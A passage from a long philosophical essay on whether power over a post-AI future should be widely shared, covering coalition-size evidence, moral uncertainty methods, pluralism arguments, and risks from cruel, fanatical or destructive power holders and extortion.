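The theory's main early test, the 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, reported that moving from the smallest coalitions to the largest cut illiteracy by 20% to 40% and added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious statistical error in these results. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated, and the book's method credited everything they had in common to coalition size, so its estimates for coalition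 size were the same as if democracy had been left out of the analysis. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 33 of the 70 estimates lost statistical significance or changed sign. The original illiteracy estimates were about three times too large, and the life expectancy estimate was more than four times too large.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. The dispute is mostly about whether coalition size or some other feature of democracy causes these effects. That matters a lot for selectorate theory but less for the choice between narrow and broad rule, since either answer is a reason to prefer governments that depend on more people.

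The book's measure of coalition size was also crude, with only five possible values. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) built another from the indicators of V-Dem, a research project that measures features of democracy. Melnick and colleagues used it to study 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, comparing each country with itself over time. An increase in coalition size from roughly the 25th to the 70th percentile was associated with an increase of about 0.4 standard deviations in public goods and 1.2 standard deviations in freedom of assembly.

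That study measures public goods by how equally political groups can use public services, so a country where everyone gets equally poor services could score well. Its data on coalition size and public services both come from V-Dem, so any bias in V-Dem's assessments could affect both. A test within Tanzania avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* that districts with larger winning coalitions got more health care and household electricity, while those with smaller ones got more maize vouchers and road construction.

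Even if coalition size affects what leaders provide, a larger coalition may not lead to goods for everyone. *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* (Arena and Nicoletti, 2014) argues that selectorate theory's core assumptions don't clearly predict more public goods in inclusive regimes. Leaders might instead provide club goods, which benefit a large group of supporters and exclude everyone else. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* adds that many public goods require a capable state, so a broad coalition may not be enough. And narrow coalitions in China and Vietnam have overseen rapid development and provided many public goods.

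Melnick and colleagues also found that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in power. Between a leader's first and tenth years, provision falls by about a tenth of a standard deviation, even with coalition size held constant. They argue that supporters who have survived the early purges expect to stay in the coalition, so the leader can give them less and still rely on them to suppress revolts. A ruler with obedient AI soldiers and officials might not need these supporters.

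## Pluralism as a hedge against moral error

Trade and shared funding help people get more of what they already want, but their goals could be morally mistaken. Many people see widely shared power as a hedge against such mistakes. They may mean that it narrows the range of possible outcomes, that it gives every plausible moral view some of the resources, that it helps people notice and reverse errors, or that variety is good in itself. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and some are much stronger than others.

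### Narrowing the range of outcomes

In the neutral model, adding independent rulers reduces the variance of the future's value without changing its expected value. Similarly, an investor who buys shares in a hundred companies instead of one can expect the same average return with much less risk of losing everything.

A narrower range clearly helps someone with easily satisfied values, because even a small share of the galaxies, used well, is nearly enough for them. Forethought's essay on moral diversity assumes that the right moral view is linear, but says that diminishing returns are plausible and would probably strengthen the case for diversity. Someone with linear values gains from the narrower range only if they are risk-averse about total value, meaning they would accept less good on average for more certainty.

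One reason for caution about gambling with the future is that the gamble happens only once. A casino can count on its average winnings because it takes thousands of bets, but humanity has one future, so it is hard to accept a 99% chance of a worthless future for the sake of an average that will never occur. This is a better reason than the one investors usually have, which is that losing their savings would hurt them more than doubling their savings would help. The investors' reason doesn't apply to linear values, on which the ten-billionth flourishing galaxy is worth as much as the first. Knowing in advance how many of these galaxies there will be also wouldn't improve the lives of the people in them.

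But caution can greatly reduce the expected good. Suppose someone values each outcome by the square root of the share of the possible good it achieves. They will find a guaranteed quarter of the possible good as attractive as an even chance of all of it. They will also find a guaranteed ten-thousandth as attractive as a 1% chance of all of it, even though the guaranteed option has 99% less expected good.

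Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless, timid or inconsistent. Suppose someone is guaranteed one well-used galaxy. They can double the number of galaxies as often as they like, but each doubling cuts their chance of getting any by a tenth. After 34 doublings, they have a 2.8% chance of about 17 billion galaxies and a 97.2% chance of none. Accepting every doubling looks reckless. Refusing one looks timid, because it means turning down twice as much good to avoid a slightly lower chance of success. Accepting each doubling but preferring the original galaxy to the final gamble is inconsistent. So a person with linear values can reasonably prefer the safer future, but has no conclusive argument against someone who prefers the gamble.

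Diversification also doesn't protect against errors that nearly everyone shares. If a million rulers all wrongly believed that digital minds couldn't suffer, they would make the same mistake everywhere.

### Giving each moral view a share

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right might want each plausible view to get some of the resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She is torn between a view that favours deworming pills for children abroad and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her confidence in each view, so if she is 60% confident in the first, 60% of the money should go to deworming.

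The most popular rival method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Jane scores each option by how strongly each view favours it, then averages the scores, weighted by her credences. Suppose each view rates its own charity five times as good per dollar as the other. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the first view's score is 5d + (100 − d) and the second's is d + 5(100 − d). The average is

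0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

Each extra dollar for deworming raises the average score, so Jane should give all her money to deworming, for a score of 340. A 60–40 split scores only 308. She should still give everything to deworming if her credence in the first view were only 51%. But if the second view's scores were twice as large, she should give everything to the soup kitchens instead.

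The method therefore needs a common unit for comparing the stakes across moral views, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. It can also let a very improbable view determine the decision. Someone who thinks a religion is almost certainly false might still have to fund its missionaries instead of malaria nets, because if the religion were true, saving a soul from eternal damnation would matter so much more than saving a life.

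Kaczmarek and colleagues instead imagine a market in which each moral view has a representative, who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in that view. Representatives can spend their shares as they like, or make deals that benefit them all. In Jane's case they have nothing to trade, so the money stays split 60–40.

Deals matter when projects conflict. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a view that favours creating more happy people and a view on which creating people is wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and their efforts would cancel out. But both see some value in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two views score the result as

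10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Without a deal, f and c are each one half, and both scores are 0. The representatives choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, a rule John Nash derived from four conditions on fair bargaining. Here they spend everything on malaria nets, and each gains 3. Multiplying one view's scores by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the best deal unchanged. The method therefore needs no common unit for comparing the views' scores, and a view can't determine the deal just because its stakes are enormous.

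Fixed shares can be wasteful, though. Suppose a ruler has equal credence in a linear view and an easily satisfied one that values n well-used galaxies at n/(n + 1), and treats the two 0-to-1 scales as comparable. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the ruler would devote about 141,000 of the 20 billion galaxies to the easily satisfied view and the rest to the linear one. The outcome would score above 0.99999 on both views. If each view's representative instead starts with 10 billion galaxies, the outcome scores only 0.5 on the linear view. The other representative would lose very slightly by giving up even one galaxy, so would have no reason to do so unless the linear view's representative had something else to offer.

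### The moral parliament

A ruler who acts only on the moral view they find most likely can do badly by their own standards. In an example from Newberry and Ord, someone has 9% credence in each of ten versions of utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the most likely single view, even though this person is 90% sure it is wrong.

Newberry and Ord propose a moral parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to bargain with small minorities. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

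Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 20% in a view that forbids eating pork, and 10% in a view that counts all animals. Only the last view requires her to choose the lentil curry. But none of the delegates would object to it strongly, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on it.

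These methods can give different answers depending on how someone groups their decisions. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She finds two views equally plausible. One slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours preventing extinction. The other slightly favours helping the homeless and is strongly against killing. If she takes both decisions together, each representative can give way on the issue that matters less to its view, so she kills nobody and funds the prevention of extinction. If she takes them separately, the representatives have nothing to trade. Partly for this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected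 choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should group all the choices they can make at once. This would favour dividing the cosmos in one broad settlement rather than through a long series of separate decisions.

### Credence and headcount

None of these methods requires more than one ruler. A single ruler who was unsure which moral view was right could divide the galaxies among several. Sharing power among people weights each view by how many people hold it and how wealthy they are, which may have little to do with how credible it is. If someone has 40% credence in a view that only one person in 10,000 holds, equal shares for everyone would give that view 0.01% of the galaxies before any trade. A popular view that is almost certainly false might get most of the galaxies, and harmful views would get a share too.

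If many thoughtful people reached the same view independently, that is some evidence for it. But if a billion people hold a view because their parents did, their number adds little evidence that it is right.

Moral uncertainty supports sharing power mainly because rulers may be too sure of their moral views. A ruler with complete confidence in one view would devote every galaxy to it under any of these methods. Several confident rulers with different views would at least divide the galaxies among those views.

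### Noticing and reversing mistakes

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, but only if others are free to disagree with them. Silencing a true opinion takes away the chance to correct an error. Mill thought even false opinions were useful, because people understand their views better when they have to defend them. He also wanted people to try different ways of living, so that everyone could see how these turned out.

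*Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (Nguyen and Bailey, 2025), an outline of a paper in progress, adapts an argument from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. If every scientist worked on the best-supported theory, nobody would explore the less likely ones. Similarly, if everyone pursued the moral aims that seemed best at the time, nobody would develop unusual ones. Most of these will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the first campaigners against slavery as an example.

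A lone ruler may hear very little disagreement. According to Forethought's essay on moral diversity, someone who seized power alone could end up surrounded by yes-men who relied on them for everything. Power holders with different outlooks are better able to challenge one another. The essay suggests that most of this benefit would come from moving from one power holder to somewhere between ten and a few hundred, or from one like-minded group to several. For example, a company's leaders might share power with a government's leaders instead of either group ruling alone. The benefit disappears if power holders avoid one another and spend their time with admirers and flattering AI systems.

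A larger group is also more likely to include someone who champions a neglected value. For example, most people might care mainly about conscious experience and be unaware of a very different good that they would also want if they knew about it. A power holder who already cared about that good could use AI to develop the strongest case for it and try to persuade the others.

But the group may need only one "superreflector", even if no member already holds the neglected value. A superreflector has AI systems make the best case for every known moral outlook and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, so it expects the benefit to level off by about 10,000 power holders. A random group of 22 has a 90% chance of including a superreflector if the figure is one in ten, and a random group of 10,000 has a 63% chance if it is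 one in 10,000.

Once someone notices a mistake, the others still have to accept the correction. Suppose each power holder has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake. In a group of 11, there is a 69% chance that at least one person notices it, but only a 0.03% chance that a majority do. The group is therefore much more likely than a lone ruler to correct the mistake if one person can persuade the rest, but much less likely if a majority have to notice it for themselves.

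Persuasion depends on the power holders sharing some standard for judging arguments. One person's insight can spread to all of them if they would agree after enough reflection, but if their ultimate values differ, what one considers a correction will seem like a new mistake to another.

### Does diversity beat ability?

A well-known theorem seems to support this argument. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model people who take turns improving a solution to a problem. Each person sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution, but wherever one person gets stuck, someone else can make progress.

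*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One solver can get from a to b and from c to d. Another can get only from b to c. Averaged over the four starting points, the first solver reaches a value of 0.75 and the second reaches 0.69. But starting from a, any number of copies of the better solver get stuck at b, while the two different solvers together reach d.

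According to the theorem, a large enough group picked at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individual performers. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that this is false as originally stated and trivial once corrected. The proof needs unlimited identical copies of each solver. If there are six kinds of solver, fifty picked at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, while the best fifty out of 10,000 will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best one. The model assumes that all six kinds together always find the best solution and that no single kind always does, so a random group that includes all six must do better.

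Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten solvers picked at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group, which suggests the benefit came from randomness rather than diversity. Other researchers have defended the simulation. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Research cited in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that diversity matters more for estimating quantities, and ability for difficult technical problems.

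The biggest problem with applying the theorem to rulers with different values is its assumption, which Romaniega makes explicit, that everyone agrees on how good each solution is. A solver who ranked the four solutions in the opposite order would try to undo the others' progress. The theorem is about people who share an aim and differ in skill. At most it supports having a varied group of experts, which a lone ruler could hire.

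### How pluralism can protect mistakes

Shared power can also stop people from correcting a mistake. In the early United States, each state decided for itself whether to allow slavery. Pennsylvania could therefore start to abolish it in 1780, long before the country as a whole would have agreed to, but southern states could keep it until the Civil War. Britain's Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire with a single law in 1833, over the objections of colonial planters, though a central authority with that much power can impose a mistake just as easily.

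The more people who can block a change, the harder it is to fix anything. If a reform needs everyone's consent, and each power holder independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, it will pass 35% of the time with ten power holders and 0.5% of the time with fifty. Mill's argument supports letting many people object and experiment, which doesn't require giving each of them a veto.

Moral errors also have to be corrected before lock-in. If a thousand power holders permanently fixed the use of their galaxies at the start, each would lock in its own mistakes. Keeping decisions open for longer might therefore do more to correct errors than adding more power holders.

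### Variety for its own sake

If moral diversity is useful only for finding errors, it stops being useful once people have found the right values. Nguyen and Bailey contrast this with the bolder claim that moral diversity would be ideal even if human thinking had no limits. Some philosophers go further and value diversity for its own sake.

Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, imagine that the universe is about to end and only one space capsule will survive. It can carry three objects of unknown kinds. They would send three different kinds rather than three objects of the same kind, even though nobody would ever see them. They are less sure about bad things, but they tentatively think that if the capsule had to carry three people in excruciating pain, it would be better for all three to have the same kind of pain.

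They then imagine a genie who will arrange the whole cosmos in the morally best way. The greatest possible wellbeing might come from repeating one pattern everywhere, which would leave very little variety. One of the two authors would use variety only to break ties between arrangements with equal wellbeing, while the other would sacrifice a little wellbeing for it.

If variety is only a small bonus, it will rarely be a deciding reason for who should hold power. If it accounts for 5% of the value of the best future, for example, a completely uniform future loses at most five percentage points. Variety matters much more if it is one of the factors in Moorhouse and MacAskill's product, because a variety score of 0.1 would then reduce an otherwise perfect future to a tenth of its value. The genie example is evidence for treating variety as a small bonus, but Baum and Owe caution that their intuitions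 are tentative.

The value of moral diversity is harder to defend than the value of variety among objects. Baum and Owe point out that someone who is confident in their own moral view will think that people who disagree are pursuing worse aims. Schwitzgebel nevertheless considers moral diversity valuable in itself. He asks what we would hope for on a distant planet that we could never see or affect, and expects most readers to prefer inhabitants with varied opinions, including about ethics. He argues that many ethical questions have no single best answer, and that the values of a farmer and a civil rights lawyer are inseparable from their different ways of life. A reader objected that if there is a right answer about whether to pull the lever in a trolley case, it seems odd to hope that some people will get it wrong.

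Even if Schwitzgebel is right, his thought experiment is about variety among a planet's inhabitants, which doesn't require variety among its rulers. A lone ruler who valued variety could fill the galaxies with many kinds of society, and ten billion voters might make the cosmos much more uniform if they agreed to spend everything on one shared good.

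## Whether a share for everyone empowers the worst values

If everyone gets a share of the galaxies, people who enjoy hurting others get one too. Suppose that 1% of people would use their power cruelly. There is then a 1% chance that a randomly chosen sole ruler would use everything cruelly, while under equal shares cruel people would certainly control 1% of the resources. In the neutral model, where harm is proportional to the resources behind it, the expected harm is the same. Equal shares are therefore worse on this count only if a little power in cruel hands does disproportionate harm, or if cruel people would have less power under some narrower arrangement.

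### How common are harmful values?

Nobody has good data on how many people would still want others to suffer if they were completely secure. Guesses in the online debate about Putin's extrapolated volition ranged from 1% to 50%. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* thought the high guesses grouped very different people together. Many might want revenge on particular enemies, but the commenter estimated that under 5% would want large-scale suffering after reflection, because the world would look very different if more did.

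*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, gives a more detailed estimate for ideological fanatics. It defines them as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including violence. Unlike sadists, many of them act from sincere moral conviction. The essay puts their number at 500 million to 1 billion, or 6% to 12% of the world's population.

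No survey measures all these traits together, so the essay mostly uses support for ideological violence as a stand-in. It estimates that supporters include about 400 million Muslims, 200 to 250 million Christians, 50 to 400 million ethno-nationalists, and 5 to 50 million communists and other left-wing revolutionaries, with some overlap. The figure for Muslims draws on a 2013 survey of 39 countries, which implied that about 350 million Muslims supported the death penalty for leaving Islam.

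Agreeing with a harsh survey statement falls well short of fanaticism as the essay defines it. Its evidence on American Christians includes the finding that 20% of adults agree that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over all areas of society, but the survey question doesn't mention violence. Even a defender of the essay guessed that only about a quarter of the Christians it counts would meet the strict definition. Critics also point out that many people in such movements mellow or leave when their social circumstances change. The essay calls its estimate highly uncertain and says it depends heavily on the cutoff for counting someone as a fanatic.

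Althaus and his co-authors also asked 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment, and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They looked for people who agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" as the time the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% met all three conditions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did. Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism.

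These results are alarming but are poor evidence of how many people would really build a hell. The questions were hypothetical, the online samples weren't representative, and many respondents contradicted themselves between questions.

### Would narrower power keep cruel people out?

If competition for power favours cruel people, a sole ruler is more dangerous than equal shares. In the earlier example, selection by repeated halving raised the chance of a malevolent ruler from 1% to 7.5%, which would make the expected harm 7.5 times as high as under equal shares.

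Competition for power might also screen out some of the worst values. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that ruining the future through torture would take fanatical devotion, and that people this fanatical can't hold power because competitive positions require a largely intact mind. If so, equal shares would empower people whom competition now keeps out.

History gives this argument limited support. Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held fanatical views years before they took power, so they clearly didn't have to be moderate to gain it. But fanatics may have less power today than equal shares would give them. Althaus and his co-authors identify only three authoritarian states where a fanatical ideology clearly governs: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. If 6% to 12% of people are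 fanatics, equal shares would give them 12 to 24 times the share of resources that those states have now. The comparison is rough, because fanatics elsewhere also vote and own property, and many people in those three countries are not fanatics. Still, spreading power equally could increase the influence of fanatics even if it reduced that of ruthless individuals.

### When a little cruelty is enough

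Harm may not be proportional to resources, because some cruel wishes take few resources to satisfy. For example, someone who wants revenge on a few enemies would not take more revenge if they had the resources of another galaxy.

Spreading power among more people increases the expected amount of cruelty if cruel desires are easily satisfied, just as it increases the expected amount of good if good desires are. Suppose 1% of people are cruel, and each of them wants 1,000 victims, however much they own. A randomly chosen sole ruler has a 1% chance of being cruel, so the expected number of victims is ten. If eight billion people have shares, 80 million of them are cruel, and they have 80 billion victims in total.

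But a few people might want as much cruelty as possible. If a galaxy could hold a trillion victims, a sole ruler of 20 billion galaxies with this wish could create 20 billion trillion. Even if only one person in a billion had the wish, the expected number of victims under a randomly chosen ruler would be 20 trillion, far more than the 80 billion victims of petty tyrants. So if we count victims, these rare people matter most, and spreading power doesn't change the number of victims we should expect from them.

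On some moral views, whether there are any victims matters more than how many there are. Someone might think that torturing even one person forever is worse than having no future at all, however many other people flourish. If 1% of people would do this, there is a 1% chance that a lone ruler would, but a more than 99% chance that at least one of 500 independent power holders would. People with this view have a strong reason to oppose equal shares unless something prevents torture.

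By contrast, giving suffering a heavy but finite weight lowers the expected value equally under a lone ruler and under equal shares, as in the earlier example where bads weighed a hundred times as much as goods.

### Paying people not to be cruel

Equal shares have one advantage that a sole ruler can't offer: other people can pay the cruel ones to stop. Suppose cruel people control a fraction s of the galaxies, and value a galaxy put to some harmless use at a fraction b of one devoted to cruelty. To be as well off without cruelty, they need

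s/b

of all the galaxies. If s is 1% and b is one half, they need 2% of the galaxies, so the others must give up only another 1%. If b is one tenth, they need 10%. If b is below 1%, even all the galaxies wouldn't be enough.

Some cruel people might accept a substitute for real victims. A commenter on Habryka's essay suggested that sadists mainly want the feeling of power over others, which technology might provide without victims. Habryka doubted this because, by the same reasoning, every human preference would be a preference for a feeling. Even so, some sadists would probably accept convincing victims who felt nothing.

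Fanatics would be much harder to bargain with. If they believe certain people deserve to suffer, a painless imitation would not satisfy them, and they may see any compromise as a betrayal. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus contrasted them with people who like wild nature and tolerate the animal suffering in it. These people don't want the suffering for its own sake, so they might let others remove it in return for enough resources.

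### One person who can ruin everything

Some people might want to ruin the future for everyone. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. With more advanced technology, a single person might start a wasteful race to grab distant galaxies, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything it reached.

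If each of N power holders independently has a probability d of being such a destroyer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^N.

If d is one in a million, this chance is about 1% with 10,000 power holders, 63% with a million, and almost 100% with eight billion.

Forethought's essay on moral diversity adds destroyers to its model of bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers. The future is now worth something only if there are no destroyers and at least one bodhisattva or rival. The chance of this is the chance of having no destroyers minus the chance that everyone is an easygoer. With p and q as the rates of bodhisattvas and rivals,

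E[V] = [p/(p + q)] × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N].

When the rates are small, this is very close to

E[V] ≈ [p/(p + q)] × [e^(−dN) − e^(−(p + q + d)N)].

Adding power holders lowers the first exponential, because a destroyer becomes more likely. It also lowers the second, because a group made up entirely of easygoers becomes less likely. The best N is where these two effects balance:

d × e^(−dN) = (p + q + d) × e^(−(p + q + d)N).

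Solving for N gives

N = ln[(p + q + d)/d]/(p + q).

If bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000 and destroyers are one in a million, the best number is ln(201)/0.0002, or about 26,500.

| Number of power holders | Chance of at least one destroyer | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 26,500 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 45% |
| 1 million | 63% | 18% |
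| 10 million | over 99.99% | 0.002% |

The peak is broad, so 100,000 power holders do almost as well as 26,500. The best number depends little on d, which appears only inside the logarithm. Forethought's "wild guess" is that d lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Across that range, the best number rises only from about 5,500 to about 50,000, and the expected value at the best number goes from 19% to almost 50%.

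The model assumes that any destroyer would succeed, which Forethought considers unlikely. Success is most plausible if power holders have already spread across space and a destroyer works in secret until the others can no longer intervene. The others could probably foresee this and demand verifiable promises before letting anyone leave the solar system. Owning galaxies also doesn't have to include the right to conduct whatever experiments the owner likes there.

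Doubt about whether one person could destroy everything makes a large difference. If there is a 10% chance that one person could, the expected value with eight billion power holders is 45%, because the future is safe in the other 90% of cases. The best group size gives just under 50%. In that case, the risk is a reason to control dangerous technology, but only a weak reason to deny most people a share.

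### Why trade invites threats

Someone who would give up resources to prevent suffering can also be extorted. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. She doesn't want to hurt them, and would never have thought of it if Bob didn't care. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would be better without her.

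Suppose Alice gains five galaxies if Bob gives in, but must spend one carrying out the threat if he refuses. If the chance that he gives in is y, making the threat pays on average when

5y − (1 − y) > 0,

which means when y is above one sixth. Bob can remove the incentive by refusing every demand, but only if Alice believes he will. If she has already bound herself to act, his refusal leads to an executed threat, meaning harm that someone does because they threatened it to extract a concession. If he pays, others learn that threatening him works.

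The unbreakable contracts that could make moral trade easier might also make threats more believable. Alice could bind herself to carry out a threat to hurt the animals, just as an honest trader binds herself to keep a promise. Fanatics might have an advantage, since Althaus and his co-authors expect people to believe a fanatic's threats more readily than a fanatic's promises. Compassionate people would be at a disadvantage because they have more to fear and may be less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

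A sole ruler with no rivals would be safe from extortion, which becomes possible once there are two power holders with different values. Moral trade also requires power holders with different values, so avoiding extortion completely would mean giving up moral trade.

The damage from executed threats depends on how a moral view combines goods and bads. Suppose again that 1% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are used to carry out threats and the rest are put to good use, and that n galaxies are worth n/(n + 1), as on the earlier view. If this view values goods and bads separately and then adds the results, the 19.8 billion good galaxies are worth almost 1 and the 200 million bad ones almost −1, so the total is about 0. If it first subtracts the bad galaxies from the good ones, 19.6 billion remain and the future is still worth almost 1, unless bads weigh far more than goods.

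MacAskill and Moorhouse reach these conclusions about a future in which people trade freely and carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Moral view | Prospect of a mostly great future |
| --- | --- |
| Goods have a ceiling; goods and bads counted together; bads not especially heavy | Likely |
| Goods have a ceiling; goods and bads counted together; bads much heavier | Unlikely |
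| Goods have a ceiling; goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely |
| Goods have no ceiling; bads not especially heavy | Uncertain |
| Goods have no ceiling; bads much heavier | Unlikely |

When a view counts goods and bads separately, the future's value also depends on whether there is a limit on how much bads can count. If that limit is at least as large as the limit on goods, the future is worth zero at most. If bads have no limit, the future is probably worse than extinction. When goods have no limit and bads are not weighted especially heavily, threats are a smaller problem than the difficulty of finding compromises between linear views.

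If people could prevent such threats, views with a ceiling would do well from trade, and only the linear views would still have trouble. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice. But they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. They say they haven't studied the problem closely. Others have published little about it, partly because learning about threats might lead people to make them. The table is a useful guide to which moral views are vulnerable, but there is hardly any evidence about how often people would carry out threats.

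### Wishes about other people

Extortionists harm others to get something else, but some people want the harm itself. Thomas Cederborg objects to proposals to build an AI that does what humanity as a whole would want, arguing that such an AI would also take account of wishes to hurt particular people. Under these proposals, a person has no special say over what others want to do to her.

Suppose ten people want Carol to suffer, she wants to be left alone, and nobody else cares. If all these wishes are equally strong and the AI adds them up, Carol loses ten to one. If it looks for a bargain instead, the ten can ask for something in return for leaving her alone. Carol then has to give something up for safety she should have had from the start.

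*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* offers a more hopeful view of groups. It suggests that in a group, good people might choose what is good for everyone, while selfish people might not object as long as others left them alone. That could work if most of the group's bad members were merely indifferent, but it wouldn't protect Carol from people who cared more about hurting her than about anything they could get in exchange.

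Cederborg's remedy is to give each person real influence over whether the AI acts on wishes that concern her. Carol could then veto what the ten want to do to her, however many others joined them. But the veto would have to be limited to how others treat a person. If it covered every wish that mentioned someone, a fanatic might claim that his neighbours' way of life offended him, and people could demand payment for withdrawing their objections. Even a limited veto wouldn't protect people who don't exist yet, so a cruel owner could create victims who never had a chance to object.

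Universal bans could protect those victims too. Althaus and his co-authors suggest extending the idea behind human rights law by banning acts that most moral views consider terrible. The bans would also cover some acts that fanatics find unbearable, such as the gratuitous burning of holy books. An imperfect ban could still be valuable. Suppose cruel people hold 1% of the galaxies, good people hold the rest, and a galaxy of cruelty is 1,000 times as bad as a galaxy of flourishing is good. Without a ban, the future is worth 0.99 − 10, or about −9. If a ban prevents 99% of the cruelty and nothing of value replaces it, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89.

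Everyone could also be given a share limited by the rights of others. People could use and trade their galaxies as they liked, but could never keep victims there. This would preserve most of the benefits of moral trade while reducing what cruel people could threaten to do. It would still require inspections across enormous distances and agreement about which beings could be victims.

### Who sets the limits?

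A majority might not choose the right limits. Fanatics would probably be a minority, so they couldn't easily impose their worst wishes in a vote, but they could trade their votes for harmful concessions. Requiring a supermajority would make such concessions harder to win, but it would also help minorities block things that most people value highly. Cruelty towards people whom others consider evil may also be fairly popular. In the survey by Althaus and his co-authors, more than half of participants said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved unbearable pain forever.

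If a smaller group sets the limits instead, that group holds the concentrated power that equal shares were meant to avoid. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that whoever first builds superintelligent AI that does what they want would have extraordinary influence over any charter. One reader of the essay asked who would decide which ideologies were fanatical, and thought that making all decision-makers accountable to the people they affect would be safer than screening people's beliefs.

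Another reader, a sociologist from Indonesia, warned that people who see their own ideology as reasonable can also do terrible things. Western governments supported the anti-communist killings of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966. Althaus agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and a failure to live up to liberal principles. A third reader replied that Marxists make the same excuse for communist atrocities. Althaus answered that the cases differ because the CIA had to hide its Cold War operations from Congress and the public, while concentrating power in one party was part of the communist plan.

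His answer is a good argument for courts, a free press and divided authority, but a weaker one for letting anyone exclude people because of their beliefs. Another reader pointed out that concern for the far future could itself produce fanatics, since a large enough goal can seem to justify anything. Althaus shared this worry.

Banning specific acts gives the authorities less room for abuse than deciding who is too fanatical to have a share. Torture is easier to define than fanaticism, and a ban on it lets people keep their galaxies whatever they believe. But somebody must be able to stop torture in any galaxy against the owner's will, and an enforcer that powerful could also impose its own values.

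## Conflict, competition and waste when power is divided

An authority that could stop torture in any galaxy would be a singleton, because nobody else could resist it. But most arguments for creating a singleton start from a worry that has little to do with cruelty: independent powers, each acting sensibly, could produce a future none of them wanted.

Bostrom (2005) argues in *What is a Singleton?* that any singleton, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems. It could prevent arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war, and wasteful races to settle space. Suppose two states each spend 30% of their income on weapons. Both would be just as safe if each spent 5%, but whichever cut its spending first would be at the other's mercy, so neither does. Extortion requires someone willing to do harm, but these two states could waste a quarter of their income even with excellent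 rulers.

### Futures that nobody chooses

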